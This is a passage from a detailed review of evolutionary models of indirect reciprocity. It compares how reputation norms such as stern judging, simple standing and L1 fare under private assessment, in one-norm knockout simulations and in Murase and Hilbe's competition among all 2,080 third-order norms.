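The second criterion also depends on how easily a norm returns after defectors have taken over, which may explain much of the pattern in the simulations. Schmid points out that under L3, L4, L5 and L6, a defector can get a good name by refusing another defector. ALLD predominated under these same four norms. This way of gaining a good name hardly matters when such a norm is common, but when defectors are common, the norm's first followers waste help on them, as the first discriminators did in the public model. Under L1, L2 and L7, a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays bad, so the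 first followers of these norms waste less help.

But the criteria are only part of the explanation, because the two studies also used different mutants. An ALLG mutant judges everyone good but makes assessment errors like everybody else. At μ = 0.01 she refuses one person in a hundred, and most observers condemn her for it. ALLC ignores reputations and never refuses. Among followers of simple standing, with b = 5 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

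| Player | How often she helps | Her goodness | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-standing resident | 98.0% | 98.0% | 3.92 |
| ALLG mutant | 99% | 98.04% | 3.91 |
| ALLC mutant | 100% | 99% | 3.95 |

Simple standing is therefore evolutionarily stable against the other 15 norms at b/c = 5, but ALLC can invade it at the same ratio, even in an infinite population. Hilbe and colleagues included ALLC in their simulations, so simple standing would have been vulnerable there by either criterion.

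The stability tests by Hilbe and colleagues and by Fujimoto and Ohtsuki agree quite well. Hilbe and colleagues tested whether a single ALLC or ALLD mutant among 49 residents would earn at least as much as the residents. L6 and L8 were unstable in most cases, L2 and L5 were the most resistant, and the other four norms resisted both mutants only under a small set of conditions. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki later divided the eight norms into the same three groups.

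A norm can resist both free riders and still be unstable. With c = 1, L2 resists both when b is between about 1.5 and 5, but Schmid shows that another mutant can invade it throughout that range. This mutant follows L2 except that it condemns good donors for refusing to help bad recipients. L2 might therefore have done worse in the simulations if people could have adopted similar norms.

A successful invasion by ALLC doesn't always end cooperation. When Hilbe and colleagues raised the mutation rate to 1 percent, so that several strategies were often present at once, L1, L2 and L7 could each coexist with ALLC and maintain cooperation much of the time. Cooperation was highest at mutation rates between 1 and 10 percent. Although L1 is not stable against ALLC under these conditions, a mixture of the two can be cooperative and fairly durable.

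### How much of the ranking problem remains

The test is much more selective when norms can invade each other. With b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.01, simple standing is the only cooperative second-order norm that passes. Stern judging fails at every b/c and every positive error rate, which is a strong reason to reject it if people are expected to judge privately and interact for long enough. The comparisons under public judgment could not show this, and several favoured stern judging.

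But when errors rise to 10 percent and b/c is still 5, ALLG can invade simple standing, and ALLB is the only ESS left. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* analyzes which norms, up to third-order rules, can invade which under private assessment. If people interact for long enough, several cooperative norms are evolutionarily stable, possibly more than when reputations are public. Different rules can lead to the same rate of cooperation, so choosing among stable norms is again difficult, and third-order rules add more candidates.

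Whether people end up with simple standing or with universal defection still depends on which norm is common at the start. Simple standing keeps mutants out better than stern judging does, and its followers earn almost twice as much. Yet a few of them cannot take over a stern-judging population, and they do even worse in a population of defectors. ALLB is evolutionarily stable under all conditions, so no small group following any of the other 15 norms can invade it.

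These results also cover only one mutant norm at a time in an otherwise uniform population. A third norm could change the outcome, for example by weakening the residents enough for a more cooperative norm to spread. Simulations in which many norms compete at once can capture such effects, but Fujimoto and Ohtsuki object that some of these simulations, including the one by Yamamoto and colleagues, allow only small mutations and so never expose a cooperative norm directly to free riders.

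## What does removing one norm at a time from a simulation reveal?

Yamamoto and colleagues let all 16 second-order norms compete under private assessment, then repeated the competition with one norm missing. They borrowed the idea from genetics, where researchers disable one gene in an animal and infer its function from how the animal differs from a normal one. Removing a norm can reveal a role that an ESS test cannot detect, because cooperation may never evolve without a norm that almost nobody follows once cooperation is common.

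### The model

The population has 500 players, and each has a norm and a private opinion of everyone else. The simulation treats a norm's four-letter code as a string of four genes. Everyone uses the discriminator's action rule. A run lasts 1,000 generations of 500 rounds each:

1. At the start of the run, each player gets one of the 16 norms at random.
2. At the start of each generation, everyone thinks everyone is good, and all payoffs are zero.
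3. In each round, every player acts as a donor once, with a random recipient. She helps if she thinks the recipient is good. With probability q, she does the opposite of what she intended.
4. Every player then updates her opinion of each donor, using her own norm and her own opinion of the recipient. With probability p, she records the opposite verdict. In the first round, observers treat each donor's action as random. Players always think well of themselves.
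5. At the end of the generation, each player draws two "parents" from the population. If U is a player's total payoff and U_min is the lowest in the population, her chance of being drawn is proportional to (U − U_min)².
6. The player builds a new norm by copying each letter from one parent or the other with equal probability, which is called crossover. Each letter then mutates to its opposite with probability 0.01.

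A player twice as far above the minimum as another is four times as likely to be drawn, because the distance is squared. The cost c is 1. Yamamoto and colleagues tried benefits b from 3 to 6, with b = 5 in the typical runs. They set p and q both to 0 or both to 0.001 and ran each version 50 times. With b = 5, a player in a fully cooperative population earns 2,000 per generation.

### From strict norms to tolerant ones

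Without errors, the most common norm usually changed from shunning to stern judging, then to simple standing and finally to ALLG. Runs that started with only ALLB players followed similar paths.

Defection spreads first because refusing to help hardly affects a player's reputation in an even mixture of all 16 norms, where half the norms approve of any given action. An ALLB player therefore earns about 2.5 per round, while an ALLG player earns about 1.5 because helping reduces its payoff.

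ALLB and shunning then make up most of the population. Their codes, BBBB and GBBB, differ only in how they judge helping a good recipient, which hardly matters when almost nobody helps. A lone shunner makes at most about one donation per generation, compared with about 250 for a lone stern judge. Shunners start to out-earn defectors when they make up a fifth of the population, the same tipping point as under public assessment. But in an even mixture of the two norms, shunners earn at most about 3 points more per generation, because they soon run out of people they consider good.

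Stern judging gives a much larger advantage. Its followers approve of one another's refusals to help bad people, so without errors they keep helping each other through all 500 rounds. If half the population are stern judges and the rest are shunners who no longer think well of anyone, the stern judges earn about 1.83 per round and the shunners 0.83, a difference of about 500 points per generation. This explains why cooperation rises so abruptly in the simulations. But the stern judges also need to make up about a fifth of the population before they earn more than the shunners, so mutation, crossover and chance have to bring them to that share.

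Once nearly everyone is good, a norm's verdicts on donors who meet bad recipients rarely matter, so more tolerant norms can enter. The population ends up as a mixture of simple standing, image scoring, ALLG and GGGB, a norm that condemns only refusing a bad recipient. All four approve of any act of help, so their followers agree about anyone who has just helped. A stern judge sometimes refuses someone the others consider good. This saves her 1, but she can lose help worth 5 from each observer who condemns the refusal. She therefore loses more than she saves if those observers make up over a fifth of the population. *A Theoretical Approach to Norm Ecosystems* (Uchida, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) found, in a version without errors, that whether stern judging dies out depends on how players copy norms.

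Crossover also helps the four tolerant norms persist together. Their codes all begin with GG and cover every combination of the last two letters. A player with one image-scoring parent (GGBB) and one ALLG parent (GGGG) is equally likely to end up with any of the four.

When the simulation included errors, stern judging rarely became the most common norm, and more runs passed through image scoring. Neither norm can sustain full cooperation once people make mistakes. With both error rates at 0.001, a population that followed only stern judging or only image scoring would help about 72 percent of the time on average over a generation, and 57 percent by the last round. Under simple standing, the rate would stay above 99 percent.

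### Removing a norm from the start

Yamamoto and colleagues knocked out a norm by giving any player about to adopt it one of the other 15 at random. They called a norm indispensable if cooperation averaged less than 10 percent after 1,000 generations without it.

Shunning and image scoring were indispensable with or without errors. Simple standing was indispensable only with errors; when there were no errors, cooperation could still evolve without this norm if b was large enough. Removing stern judging limited cooperation to about 30 percent when there were no errors, even if b was large, but with errors cooperation could still evolve fully if b was large enough.

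Shunning almost disappears once cooperation is established, and image scoring survives only as a minority. Yamamoto and colleagues call these two "unsung hero norms". When they removed shunning, no norm could resist ALLB. When they removed image scoring, shunning stayed too rare to displace ALLB. One likely reason is that image scorers reward anyone who has just helped, including shunners, so they count towards the fifth of the population that shunners need.

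Crossover may be another reason. Each player is drawn as a parent twice per generation on average. Suppose a single follower of simple standing (GGBG) lives among ALLB players (BBBB) and is as likely to be drawn as they are. Her child inherits the whole norm only if it copies from her all three letters that differ between the two norms, which has a probability of one eighth. She therefore passes on her whole norm an average of 0.25 times per generation. The table gives the same calculation for other norms, ignoring mutation.

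| Lone follower's norm | Surrounded by ALLB | Surrounded by shunning | Surrounded by image scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning | 1 | – | 1 |
| Image scoring | 0.5 | 1 | – |
| Stern judging | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Simple standing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Among defectors, a follower of simple standing would have to be drawn four times as often as everyone else to keep the norm from becoming rarer, but she earns less than they do. Among image scorers, the norm could avoid becoming rarer if its followers earned the same as everyone else. Shunning and image scoring may therefore be needed partly because they let the population acquire simple standing one letter at a time. That would result from how the model combines norms, and it might not apply to people who copy another person's whole norm.

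### Removing a norm after cooperation is established

A norm that is needed to start cooperation may not be needed to maintain it. *Exploring norms indispensable for both emergence and maintenance of cooperation* (Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues, 2022) tests the two roles separately by removing each norm either at the start or at generation 1,000 of 2,000. By generation 1,000, all 50 runs had become stably cooperative. The simulations used 400 players, 400 rounds per generation, b = 5 and error rates of 0.001. The table shows average cooperation at the end.

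| Norm removed | Removed at the start | Removed at generation 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| Shunning | 4.1% | 95.2% |
| Image scoring | 3.9% | 92.4% |
| Simple standing | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Stern judging | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| GGGB | 93.8% | 93.5% |
| ALLG | 63.5% | 88.0% |
| ALLB | 79.9% | 95.1% |

Removing any of the other nine norms left cooperation at about 95 percent in both experiments.

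Yamamoto and colleagues took two terms from ecology to describe these results. A pioneer species, such as the first plants to grow on cooled lava, lets others follow. A keystone species, such as the sea otter in a kelp forest, holds an existing ecosystem together. Shunning and image scoring are pioneer norms, because cooperation cannot start without them but continues if they disappear later. Simple standing is the only keystone norm, and cooperation also needs it to start.

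Payoffs explain why cooperation collapses without simple standing. Of the four tolerant norms, only simple standing and image scoring condemn a player who refuses to help a good recipient. Followers of ALLG and GGGB keep helping a defector as long as the people she refuses are good. She saves 1 per round by never helping and loses 5 times the combined share of simple standing and image scoring, so these two norms must make up more than a fifth of the population to keep defectors out. Without simple standing, image scoring has to keep them out alone, but its followers lose their good reputations with one another whenever they refuse a defector.

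The exact cutoff for calling a norm indispensable is not very important here, because the 10.9 percent for simple standing is far below the next-lowest figure for a late removal, 88 percent. The 10.9 percent would narrowly miss the 2017 cutoff of 10 percent, but the 2022 table highlights all values below 20 percent.

A single cutoff hides some partial effects. When ALLG was missing from the start, cooperation averaged 63.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 41 points across runs. This is roughly what we would expect if two thirds of the runs reached about 95 percent cooperation and the rest stayed near 4 percent. ALLG's presence apparently makes cooperation more likely to start, even though ALLG is one of the two free riders that a stable norm must keep out. Removing ALLB from the start seems to have made about one run in six fail.

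The 2022 paper concludes that societies should preserve a diversity of norms, because a society that has collapsed into defection could not rebuild cooperation without shunning and image scoring. But knocking out a norm removes it permanently, while a norm that dies out can return through mutation. The experiments therefore support a warning against permanently preventing people from adopting these norms, which is much less common than a norm going out of use.

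### Do free riders get a fair chance?

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki object that mutations in the 2017 model are too small for free riders to invade a cooperative norm directly. Turning simple standing into ALLB takes three simultaneous mutations. In a population of 500 players who all follow simple standing, this would happen about once in 2,000 generations, twice the length of a run. Turning image scoring into ALLB takes only two mutations, so if a quarter of the players were image scorers, one would become an ALLB player about once in 80 generations. Even when an ALLB player appeared, crossover would usually break up ALLB before it could spread.

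Other free riders arrive more often. ALLG and BGBG are each one mutation away from simple standing. Followers of BGBG help about half the time. As mutants, they earn only about half as much as the residents, so they don't spread.

There is also good evidence that simple standing can withstand ALLB itself. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's own analysis, which uses neither crossover nor small mutations, simple standing resists all 15 other norms at b/c = 5 when errors are rare. The late knockouts also test this, because random replacement turns some players directly into defectors. If a quarter of the 400 players would otherwise have adopted ALLG, removing it creates about seven ALLB players every generation. Cooperation still averaged 88 percent in that experiment. Uchida and colleagues also found that cooperation could become established when players copied whole norms and could mutate into any of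 the 16. Whether it did depended on the initial mixture of norms, and their model had no errors.

The objection is more damaging to the account of how cooperation begins. Without errors, the usual sequence starting from ALLB is BBBB, GBBB, GBBG, GGBG, GGGG, and each step changes exactly one letter. A model that makes single-letter changes easy will tend to produce a sequence like this, whatever the advantages of the norms in it.

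Mutation cannot be the whole explanation. When shunning is missing from the start, simple standing can appear directly among defectors. In a population of 500 ALLB players, about five per generation would mutate into shunners, and the simulation instead gives each of them one of the other 15 norms at random. A follower of simple standing therefore appears about once every three generations, or hundreds of times in a run, yet cooperation still doesn't evolve. Researchers could repeat the knockouts with players who copy whole norms to find out whether shunning is needed for its effect on payoffs or for its role in crossover. Uchida and colleagues compared ways of copying but did not remove any norms.

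### Fresh starts and other assumptions

Resetting all opinions to good at the start of each generation is especially important for shunning. The reset lets shunners help each other for a few rounds before they come to see everyone as bad, which gives them most of their advantage over defectors. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, where opinions have time to settle, shunners' advantage in reputation is only on the order of the square of the error rate, or about one in a million when errors occur once in a thousand judgements. As a result, ALLB can invade at b/c = 5. Shunning might therefore not work as a pioneer norm if people remembered each other's past behaviour from one generation to the next.

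The reset also helps stern judging and image scoring, because cooperation under either norm would otherwise eventually fall to 50 percent. Even with this help, they cannot replace simple standing, which does not need the reset.

Replacing the removed norm with a random one could also disrupt the population, because it keeps adding players with unsuitable norms. This disruption is greatest when the removed norm is common, as simple standing is in a cooperative population. But ALLG is also common there, and removing it lowers cooperation far less, so random replacement alone is unlikely to explain why cooperation collapses without simple standing. A cleaner experiment would draw another pair of parents whenever a player was about to adopt the removed norm.

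Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge two other limits in the 2017 paper. Everyone in the simulation uses the same action rule, which excludes ALLC, the mutant that can invade simple standing at b/c = 5 when opinions are private. They also removed only one norm at a time. If two norms can substitute for each other, removing either one alone has little effect, so both look dispensable. Testing every pair would take 120 knockouts and would show whether, for example, GGGB and ALLG are substitutes in a cooperative population.

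The simulations also assume that everyone sees every action and rarely misjudges it, so players with the same norm mostly agree. Murase and Hilbe (2024) proved in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if people's opinions are statistically independent, in which case even simple standing would fail as a keystone norm. A population in which people see different events lies between these cases, and the knockout results may not apply to it.

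### What "indispensable" means

Shunning is called indispensable because, in this model, cooperation did not evolve within 1,000 generations without it. With shunning removed from the start, final cooperation in the 2022 study averaged 4.1 percent with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, so probably none of the 50 runs succeeded. Even if none did, the true chance of success per run could be as high as about 6 percent, and a longer run would give cooperation more chances to evolve.

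The norms needed for cooperation can also depend on who meets whom. Yamamoto (2019), in *An analysis of co-evolution dynamics of norms and cooperation in regular networks*, studied populations where every player has the same number of connections. When that number was high, cooperation depended on norms that researchers had thought could not produce it.

The results also depend on which norms the model includes. All 16 norms in the knockout studies judge only donors, but observers can also judge recipients. Kobe University (2026) describes recipient image scoring, under which observers judge people good if they receive help and bad if they are refused it. This rule helps stop disagreements from spreading, and the researchers found it particularly effective. Simple standing is indispensable only relative to the 15 other norms in the model, so players might be able to do without it if they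 could adopt rules like recipient image scoring.

For the same reason, the knockout studies cannot establish that real societies became cooperative through shunning. People might first have cooperated with relatives or with neighbours they met repeatedly, and only later extended their help to strangers. Such a group might already have had enough discriminators to pass the tipping point without a pioneer norm. Yamamoto and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple standing seemed to matter more for human cooperation than stern judging. That result supports their account of which norms survive in a cooperative society, but the participants had grown up in societies where cooperation was already common, so their judgements are weak evidence of which norms came first.

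## Which norms win when thousands of them compete?

The knockout simulations had only 16 norms, and players could usually change just a letter or two at a time. *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) removes both restrictions. Its model includes all third-order norms, among them the leading eight, ALLC and ALLD. Players copy whole norms, any norm can mutate into any other in one step, and the action rule evolves along with the assessment rule. All players see every act, and each assesses it privately.

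Earlier simulations of private assessment mostly tested one norm at a time against the two free riders, as Schmid and colleagues did with L1 and L7. A norm that does well in these simulations may still lose to a norm they didn't include.

### Counting the norms

Most norms appear twice among the 4,096 third-order combinations, once with each way of labelling the two reputations.

A few appear only once, because swapping the labels gives back the same norm. For this to happen, the action may depend only on whether the donor and recipient have the same reputation, which leaves 4 action rules. Each verdict must also be the opposite of the verdict in the mirror-image situation, which leaves 16 assessment rules. There are therefore 4 × 16 = 64 such norms, and the number of distinct norms is

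(4,096 − 64)/2 + 64 = 2,080

The same count for second-order norms, where the donor's own reputation doesn't matter, gives 36. This is more than the 16 in the knockout studies because the action rule can now vary too.

Under 136 of the 2,080 norms, followers never help anyone (ALLD), and under another 136 they help everyone (ALLC). The norms within each group differ only in how followers judge people, which has no effect on whether they help. Of the 36 second-order norms, 10 are versions of ALLD and 10 of ALLC.

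### From takeovers to long-run frequencies

The population has 50 players, who copy each other by the rule described earlier, with w = 1. As in the earlier three-strategy calculation, mutations are so rare that the population moves from one uniform state to another whenever a mutant strategy takes over.

Each link in the chain depends on a fixation probability. If d(j) is the mutants' payoff minus the residents' when there are j mutants, a lone mutant takes over with probability

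ρ = 1 / [1 + Σ e^(−w[d(1) + … + d(k)])]

where the sum runs over k from 1 to 49. If mutants and residents always earn the same, every term in the sum is 1 and ρ is 1/50, or 2 percent. A disadvantage while mutants are few makes many of the terms large, so it can keep ρ near zero even if the mutants would do very well once common.

There is no exact formula for the payoffs under private assessment, so Murase and Hilbe had to simulate them. For each of 2,162,160 pairs of norms, they simulated all 49 possible mixtures five times, for a total of about 530 million simulations (the paper rounds its total to 550 million). Each simulation included a million donation games. This required the Fugaku supercomputer at the Japanese research institute RIKEN. RIKEN's *Simulating social norms in societies on a supercomputer* (2025) describes the result as a matrix of about 4 million entries, because each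 pair has two takeover probabilities, one in each direction.

A chain with three norms shows how these probabilities determine long-run frequencies. Suppose a cooperative norm X competes with ALLC and ALLD, with b = 5 and c = 1.

| Residents | Mutant | Chance that the mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| X | ALLC | 2% |
| ALLC | X | 2% |
| ALLC | ALLD | 67% |
| ALLD | X | r |
| X | ALLD | about 0 |
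| ALLD | ALLC | about 0 |

The 67 percent comes from the formula. The two entries of 2 percent are based on the assumption that X and ALLC earn the same, which is nearly true of several leading-eight norms. The value of r depends on how well X does among defectors.

In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Let x, a and d be the shares of time it spends with X, ALLC and ALLD. When a mutant appears, it is equally likely to be of either missing type, so that factor cancels out and the balance for ALLD and X is

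- d × r = a × 0.67
- x × 0.02 = a × 0.02 + d × r

Together these give x = 34.5a, whatever r is. The next table solves the equations for two illustrative values of r.

| r | Time with X | Time with ALLC | Time with ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 9% | 0.3% | 90% |

Both versions of X keep defectors out completely, and ALLC displaces both equally often. The first version is nine times as common only because it is more likely to return after a collapse. The method is the same with 2,080 norms, but a computer has to solve 2,080 balance equations at once.

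### Why simple standing is rare and L1 is common

Murase and Hilbe first ran this three-way contest for each norm. A norm maintains cooperation only if its followers cooperate with one another and the norm is common in the long run. Most norms failed at least one of these requirements. Generous norms recover from errors but let in free riders, while strict norms keep free riders out but their followers cooperate less.

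No second-order norm met both requirements. Stern judging (L6) was weak on both. Simple standing (L3) had a high level of cooperation but was rarely present, although Fujimoto and Ohtsuki had shown that it can be evolutionarily stable under private assessment. As with the second version of X, a lone follower of simple standing has almost no chance of taking over a population of defectors, and ALLC can replace the norm by something close to pure chance.

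Among third-order norms, L1, L2 and L7 were both cooperative and common. L1's success is surprising because it is so similar to L3. Their verdicts differ only on a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient, who becomes good under L3 and stays bad under L1. (L1 also tells the bad donor to help in this situation.)

This verdict matters mainly when defectors are common. Suppose nearly everyone defects and observers make assessment errors 1 percent of the time. Under L3, half the defectors have a good name, as they did under public assessment. Under L1, a defector with a bad name can recover only through an observer's mistake, and she keeps a good name only for as long as the people she refuses are bad. If m is the share of defectors with a good name, then

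m = 0.01 + 0.98 × m(1 − m)

which gives about 9 percent. The first follower of L3 therefore helps half of the defectors she meets, while the first follower of L1 helps about one in ten.

L1 keeps its advantage as its followers become more common. When they make up half the population, they think well of only about 2 percent of the defectors, and a defector earns about 0.1 per round. When L3's followers make up half the population instead, more than a third of the defectors have a good reputation, and a defector earns about 0.9 per round. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* had already traced the success of L1, L2, L7 and L8 to this one verdict.

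### All the norms at once

When all 36 second-order norms competed, cooperation was close to zero at every error rate that Murase and Hilbe tried, and versions of ALLD were the most common norms. With all 2,080 third-order norms, average cooperation was still below 20 percent. L1 to L5, L7 and some close variants were among the most common individual norms, but much of the time the population followed norms that do not lead to cooperation.

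The takeover probabilities show why cooperation keeps collapsing. With b = 5 and an error rate of 1 percent, the main cycle is:

1. L1, L2 or L7 takes over a population of defectors. A lone follower of any of these norms is more likely to succeed than a mutant with no effect on payoffs.
2. Other cooperative norms may replace the first one. L3 and L4 have an advantage over L2, and they can replace L1 or L7 by near-neutral drift.
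3. ALLC replaces one of these norms, also by near-neutral drift. Its followers never refuse anyone by mistake, so errors do them less harm.
4. ALLD takes over the population of unconditional helpers, usually at the first attempt.

L3 and L4 were rare in the three-way contests because they could not invade ALLD. When thousands of norms compete, they can appear after L1, L2 or L7 has removed the defectors. L3 can therefore succeed in a way that neither an ESS test nor a contest with two free riders would reveal.

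L2, which did best in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, benefits less from the larger set of norms. The strictness that protects it from ALLC also causes disagreements among its followers, so norms that approve of good donors who help bad recipients can invade. Once L3 or L4 has replaced L2, the population is no longer protected against ALLC.

Murase and Hilbe attribute the low level of cooperation to these routes, but the number of norms of each type probably matters too. A mutant is equally likely to follow any of the other 2,079 norms, so ALLC mutants appear in an L1 population 136 times as often as L1 mutants appear in a population of defectors. If the chain in the worked example contained one version of X, 136 versions of ALLC and 136 of ALLD, X's share of the time would fall from 82 percent to about 3.5 percent, with r at 10 percent and the other takeover chances unchanged. In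 the full set, several other cooperative norms can also invade ALLD, so cooperation need not fall that far.

Part of the contrast between the two contests may therefore come from how the model counts norms. It treats two defectors as following different norms if they would judge a third person differently, even though they never act on those judgements. It isn't obvious that people should be 136 times as likely to try unconditional help as to try L1. A simulation that first drew a type of behaviour, and then a norm within that type, could produce much more cooperation with the same payoffs.

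### Groups that copy each other

Murase and Hilbe then divided the population into many groups of 50. People play only with members of their own group and nearly always copy them too. Occasionally someone compares herself with a member of another group and may adopt that person's norm, and more rarely someone mutates. Each group therefore follows a single norm most of the time, but different groups can follow different norms. Selection still acts on individuals, because no group dies out or replaces another as a whole.

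A norm spreads to another group when a player there copies an outsider and the new norm then takes over her group. Players usually copy outsiders who earn more. The next table gives the probability of each step, using the takeover chances from the worked example with L1 as X and r at 10 percent.

| A member of this group | meets a member of this group | Chance of copying | Chance of then taking over | Both |
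|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | L1 | 98% | 10% | 9.8% |
| L1 | ALLD | 2% | about 0 | about 0 |
| ALLC | ALLD | 2% | 67% | 1.2% |
| ALLD | ALLC | 98% | about 0 | about 0 |

L1 spreads into groups of defectors, and defectors almost never drive it out. Defectors also spread into groups of unconditional helpers. These helpers rarely copy a defector who earns nothing, but once one does, defection usually takes over the group.

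The surviving groups of defectors help to sustain cooperation. In a single population that follows L1, there are no defectors left to exploit anyone who helps unconditionally, so ALLC can become common by drift. When there are many groups, a few of them are always defecting. They convert ALLC groups but not L1 groups, so ALLC never takes over the whole population. This requires enough groups for some variety to survive. When Murase and Hilbe simulated finite numbers of groups, the population changed from uncooperative to cooperative as the number of groups increased.

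Copying between groups also makes L1 much less dependent on mutation than it is in a single population, which needs the right mutation after every collapse. In the main simulations, 95 percent of the rare events are comparisons with outsiders and 5 percent are mutations. If 1 percent of groups already follow L1, a group of defectors is several hundred times as likely to copy L1 from one of them as to acquire it by mutation.

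With all third-order norms available, cooperation was almost complete over a wide range of benefits and error rates. In a typical run with b = 3 and an error rate of 2 percent, ALLD dominated at first. L1 then spread through more and more groups, together with a variant under which bad players refuse to help each other. Depending on the parameters, L3 and L7 sometimes became more common later, but very slowly, because players earn nearly the same under all these norms in a cooperative population. L2 and L5 stayed rare.

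Groups helped much less when only second-order norms were available. Cooperation was higher than in a single population but mostly stayed below 50 percent, and in a typical run most groups defected. The norms that are good at replacing defectors, such as L1, all rely on the donor's own reputation. With r at 0.2 percent, as in the second version of the worked example, the chance that a meeting converts a defecting group to L1 would fall from 9.8 percent to about 0.2 percent.

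At high error rates, cooperation in the grouped populations sometimes fell as the benefit of helping rose, and Murase and Hilbe could not attribute this to any particular norm. They also do not explain mathematically why L1 does so well, but suggest starting with an analysis of how it resists invasion.

### What a hand-picked set hides

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, argue that this problem affects the whole field. Researchers usually choose a handful of strategies by intuition, and the choice can decide the outcome. Their first example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and always-defect. Two of these three strategies cooperate with themselves, so the set favours cooperation before selection begins. When García and Traulsen added every other strategy that uses only the opponent's last move, cooperation fell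 modestly.

In another example, players can contribute to a common pool, refuse, or stay out of the game, and can also pay to punish others. Cooperation is common with four hand-picked strategies but collapses with all 24 combinations, because players can then also punish for antisocial reasons. If players who stay out can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain and cooperation survives under strong selection. A larger set of strategies is therefore not automatically better, since it also matters whether each one makes sense in the situation the model describes.

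García and Traulsen compare two models of indirect reciprocity, each with 50 players. In the first, everyone judges by stern judging and only the four second-order action rules compete, and cooperation is high. In the second, players can also adopt any of the 16 second-order assessment rules, and cooperation collapses. Players who act alike but judge differently earn the same payoff, so assessment rules drift until the population no longer has one that supports cooperation. This agrees with Murase and Hilbe's finding for second-order norms.

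One objection to such large sets is that they include many norms that no society has ever had. García and Traulsen reply that a rare strategy can still matter if it provides a path into or out of a common one. For example, L2 can let L3 into a population that L3 could not have entered directly. The reply is less convincing as a defence of how mutants arise, because García and Traulsen want an unbiased set, and a set that contains every norm once can still favour whichever behaviour has the most versions.

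They also want models to start from what people are known to do. Murase and Hilbe propose distinguishing L1 from stern judging by asking people how they judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient. Helping is good in this case under L1 and bad under stern judging. They cite one experiment in which adults usually approved, and a study of infants that seems to suggest the opposite.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, researchers assigned 604 people in Japan to groups by their taste in paintings, then had them rate donors in 16 scenarios. When a donor helped, the recipient's reputation affected the donor's rating more if both belonged to the rater's own group than if both were outsiders. People may therefore judge help to a bad person differently depending on whether the donor and recipient belong to their group. None of the 2,080 norms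 allows for this, because observers using them don't consider a donor's group.

Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) provide more direct evidence for L1 in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*. They collected 1,850 responses in Japan to scenarios such as one in which Alice refuses to take over Bob's night shift. Each respondent read one of 18 versions, in which Alice and Bob each had a good, bad or no particular reputation, and Alice either agreed or refused.

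The responses fell into three groups, which the researchers labelled good, neutral and bad. Helping raised a donor's reputation by one level, whoever the recipient was. Refusing to help lowered it by one level, unless the recipient was bad, when the donor's reputation stayed the same. So a bad donor who refused a bad recipient stayed bad, as under L1, whereas L3 would have made her good. Yamamoto and colleagues call this norm "gradating" and regard it as an extension of L1 to three levels. But respondents knew everyone's reputation from the scenario, so they could not disagree about it. The study therefore did not test L1's tolerance of disagreement, which is one of the main reasons L1 does well in the simulations.

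### Assumptions behind the result

The experiment also points to a neutral reputation, which models with two reputations leave out. A good person who refuses to help another good person becomes bad at once under L1, but only neutral in the participants' responses. Yamamoto and colleagues simulated a population that uses their three-level norm under public assessment, and let the eight possible action rules compete with b = 3 and c = 1. When failed help and mutation each had a rate of 2 percent, most players ended up helping everyone except those with a bad reputation, and cooperation was nearly complete. With 5 percent failed help and 1 percent mutation, the population got stuck with a strange rule that requires a third level, under which people help only those with a neutral reputation. Cooperation then stayed at about one third.

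Repeating the full competition for three reputations by the same method would be infeasible, because the 33 billion norms that Murase and colleagues checked would make about 5 × 10²⁰ pairs, compared with 2 million for two reputations.

The assumption of rare mutation is probably more important for the result in a single population. It rules out lasting mixtures of norms, which can be cooperative. With b = 5, c = 1 and assessment errors of 1 percent, followers of simple standing and ALLC earn the same in a large population when about a quarter of players follow simple standing and the rest follow ALLC. Nearly everyone helps nearly everyone in this mixture, and a rare defector would earn about 0.25 less than the others. With 50 players, chance soon eliminates one of the two norms, and if ALLC remains, defectors take over. With many thousands of players, the mixture could last a very long time.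 Hilbe and colleagues had already found that L1, L2 and L7 could coexist with ALLC when mutations were more frequent. It is unknown whether such a mixture could survive among all 2,080 norms.

Murase and Hilbe report similar results for groups of other sizes, and when people see only some of the interactions. But in these versions, several people can still witness the same act. They explain why this matters in their later study of opinion synchronization. Suppose Alice must decide whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Her reputation with Charlie depends on what he thinks of Bob. If she and Charlie have seen the same events, she can infer a good deal about his opinion of Bob from her own. If each act has only one witness, she can infer nothing, and she does best either to help everyone or to help no one. L1 would then lose its stability, as would every other cooperative norm. Murase and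 Hilbe suggest that group structure might still allow cooperation to evolve in that case, but they have not tested this.

The grouped result also depends on people playing only within their own group. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) studies two groups that follow different norms and whose members interact with each other. The groups' sizes change as they compete. In this model, stern judging usually beats image scoring, simple standing and shunning.

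## Why do simulations disagree about the winning norm?

In 2017, *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* noted that theorists had not agreed on which norms best promote cooperation, and they still have not. L1 did best in Murase and Hilbe's grouped simulations, cooperation in the knockout studies could not survive without simple standing, and several other studies ranked stern judging first.

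These three norms all approve of people who help a good recipient, condemn people who refuse to help one, and let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without losing her good reputation. They differ in only three situations, all of which involve a bad recipient.

| Situation | Stern judging | Simple standing | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good donor helps a bad recipient | bad | good | good |
| Bad donor helps a bad recipient | bad | good | good |
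| Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | good | good | bad |

Only under stern judging does helping a bad person count as bad. Whether this strictness is an advantage depends mainly on whether a model includes players who help everyone and whether observers agree about who is bad.

### Tribes with one norm each

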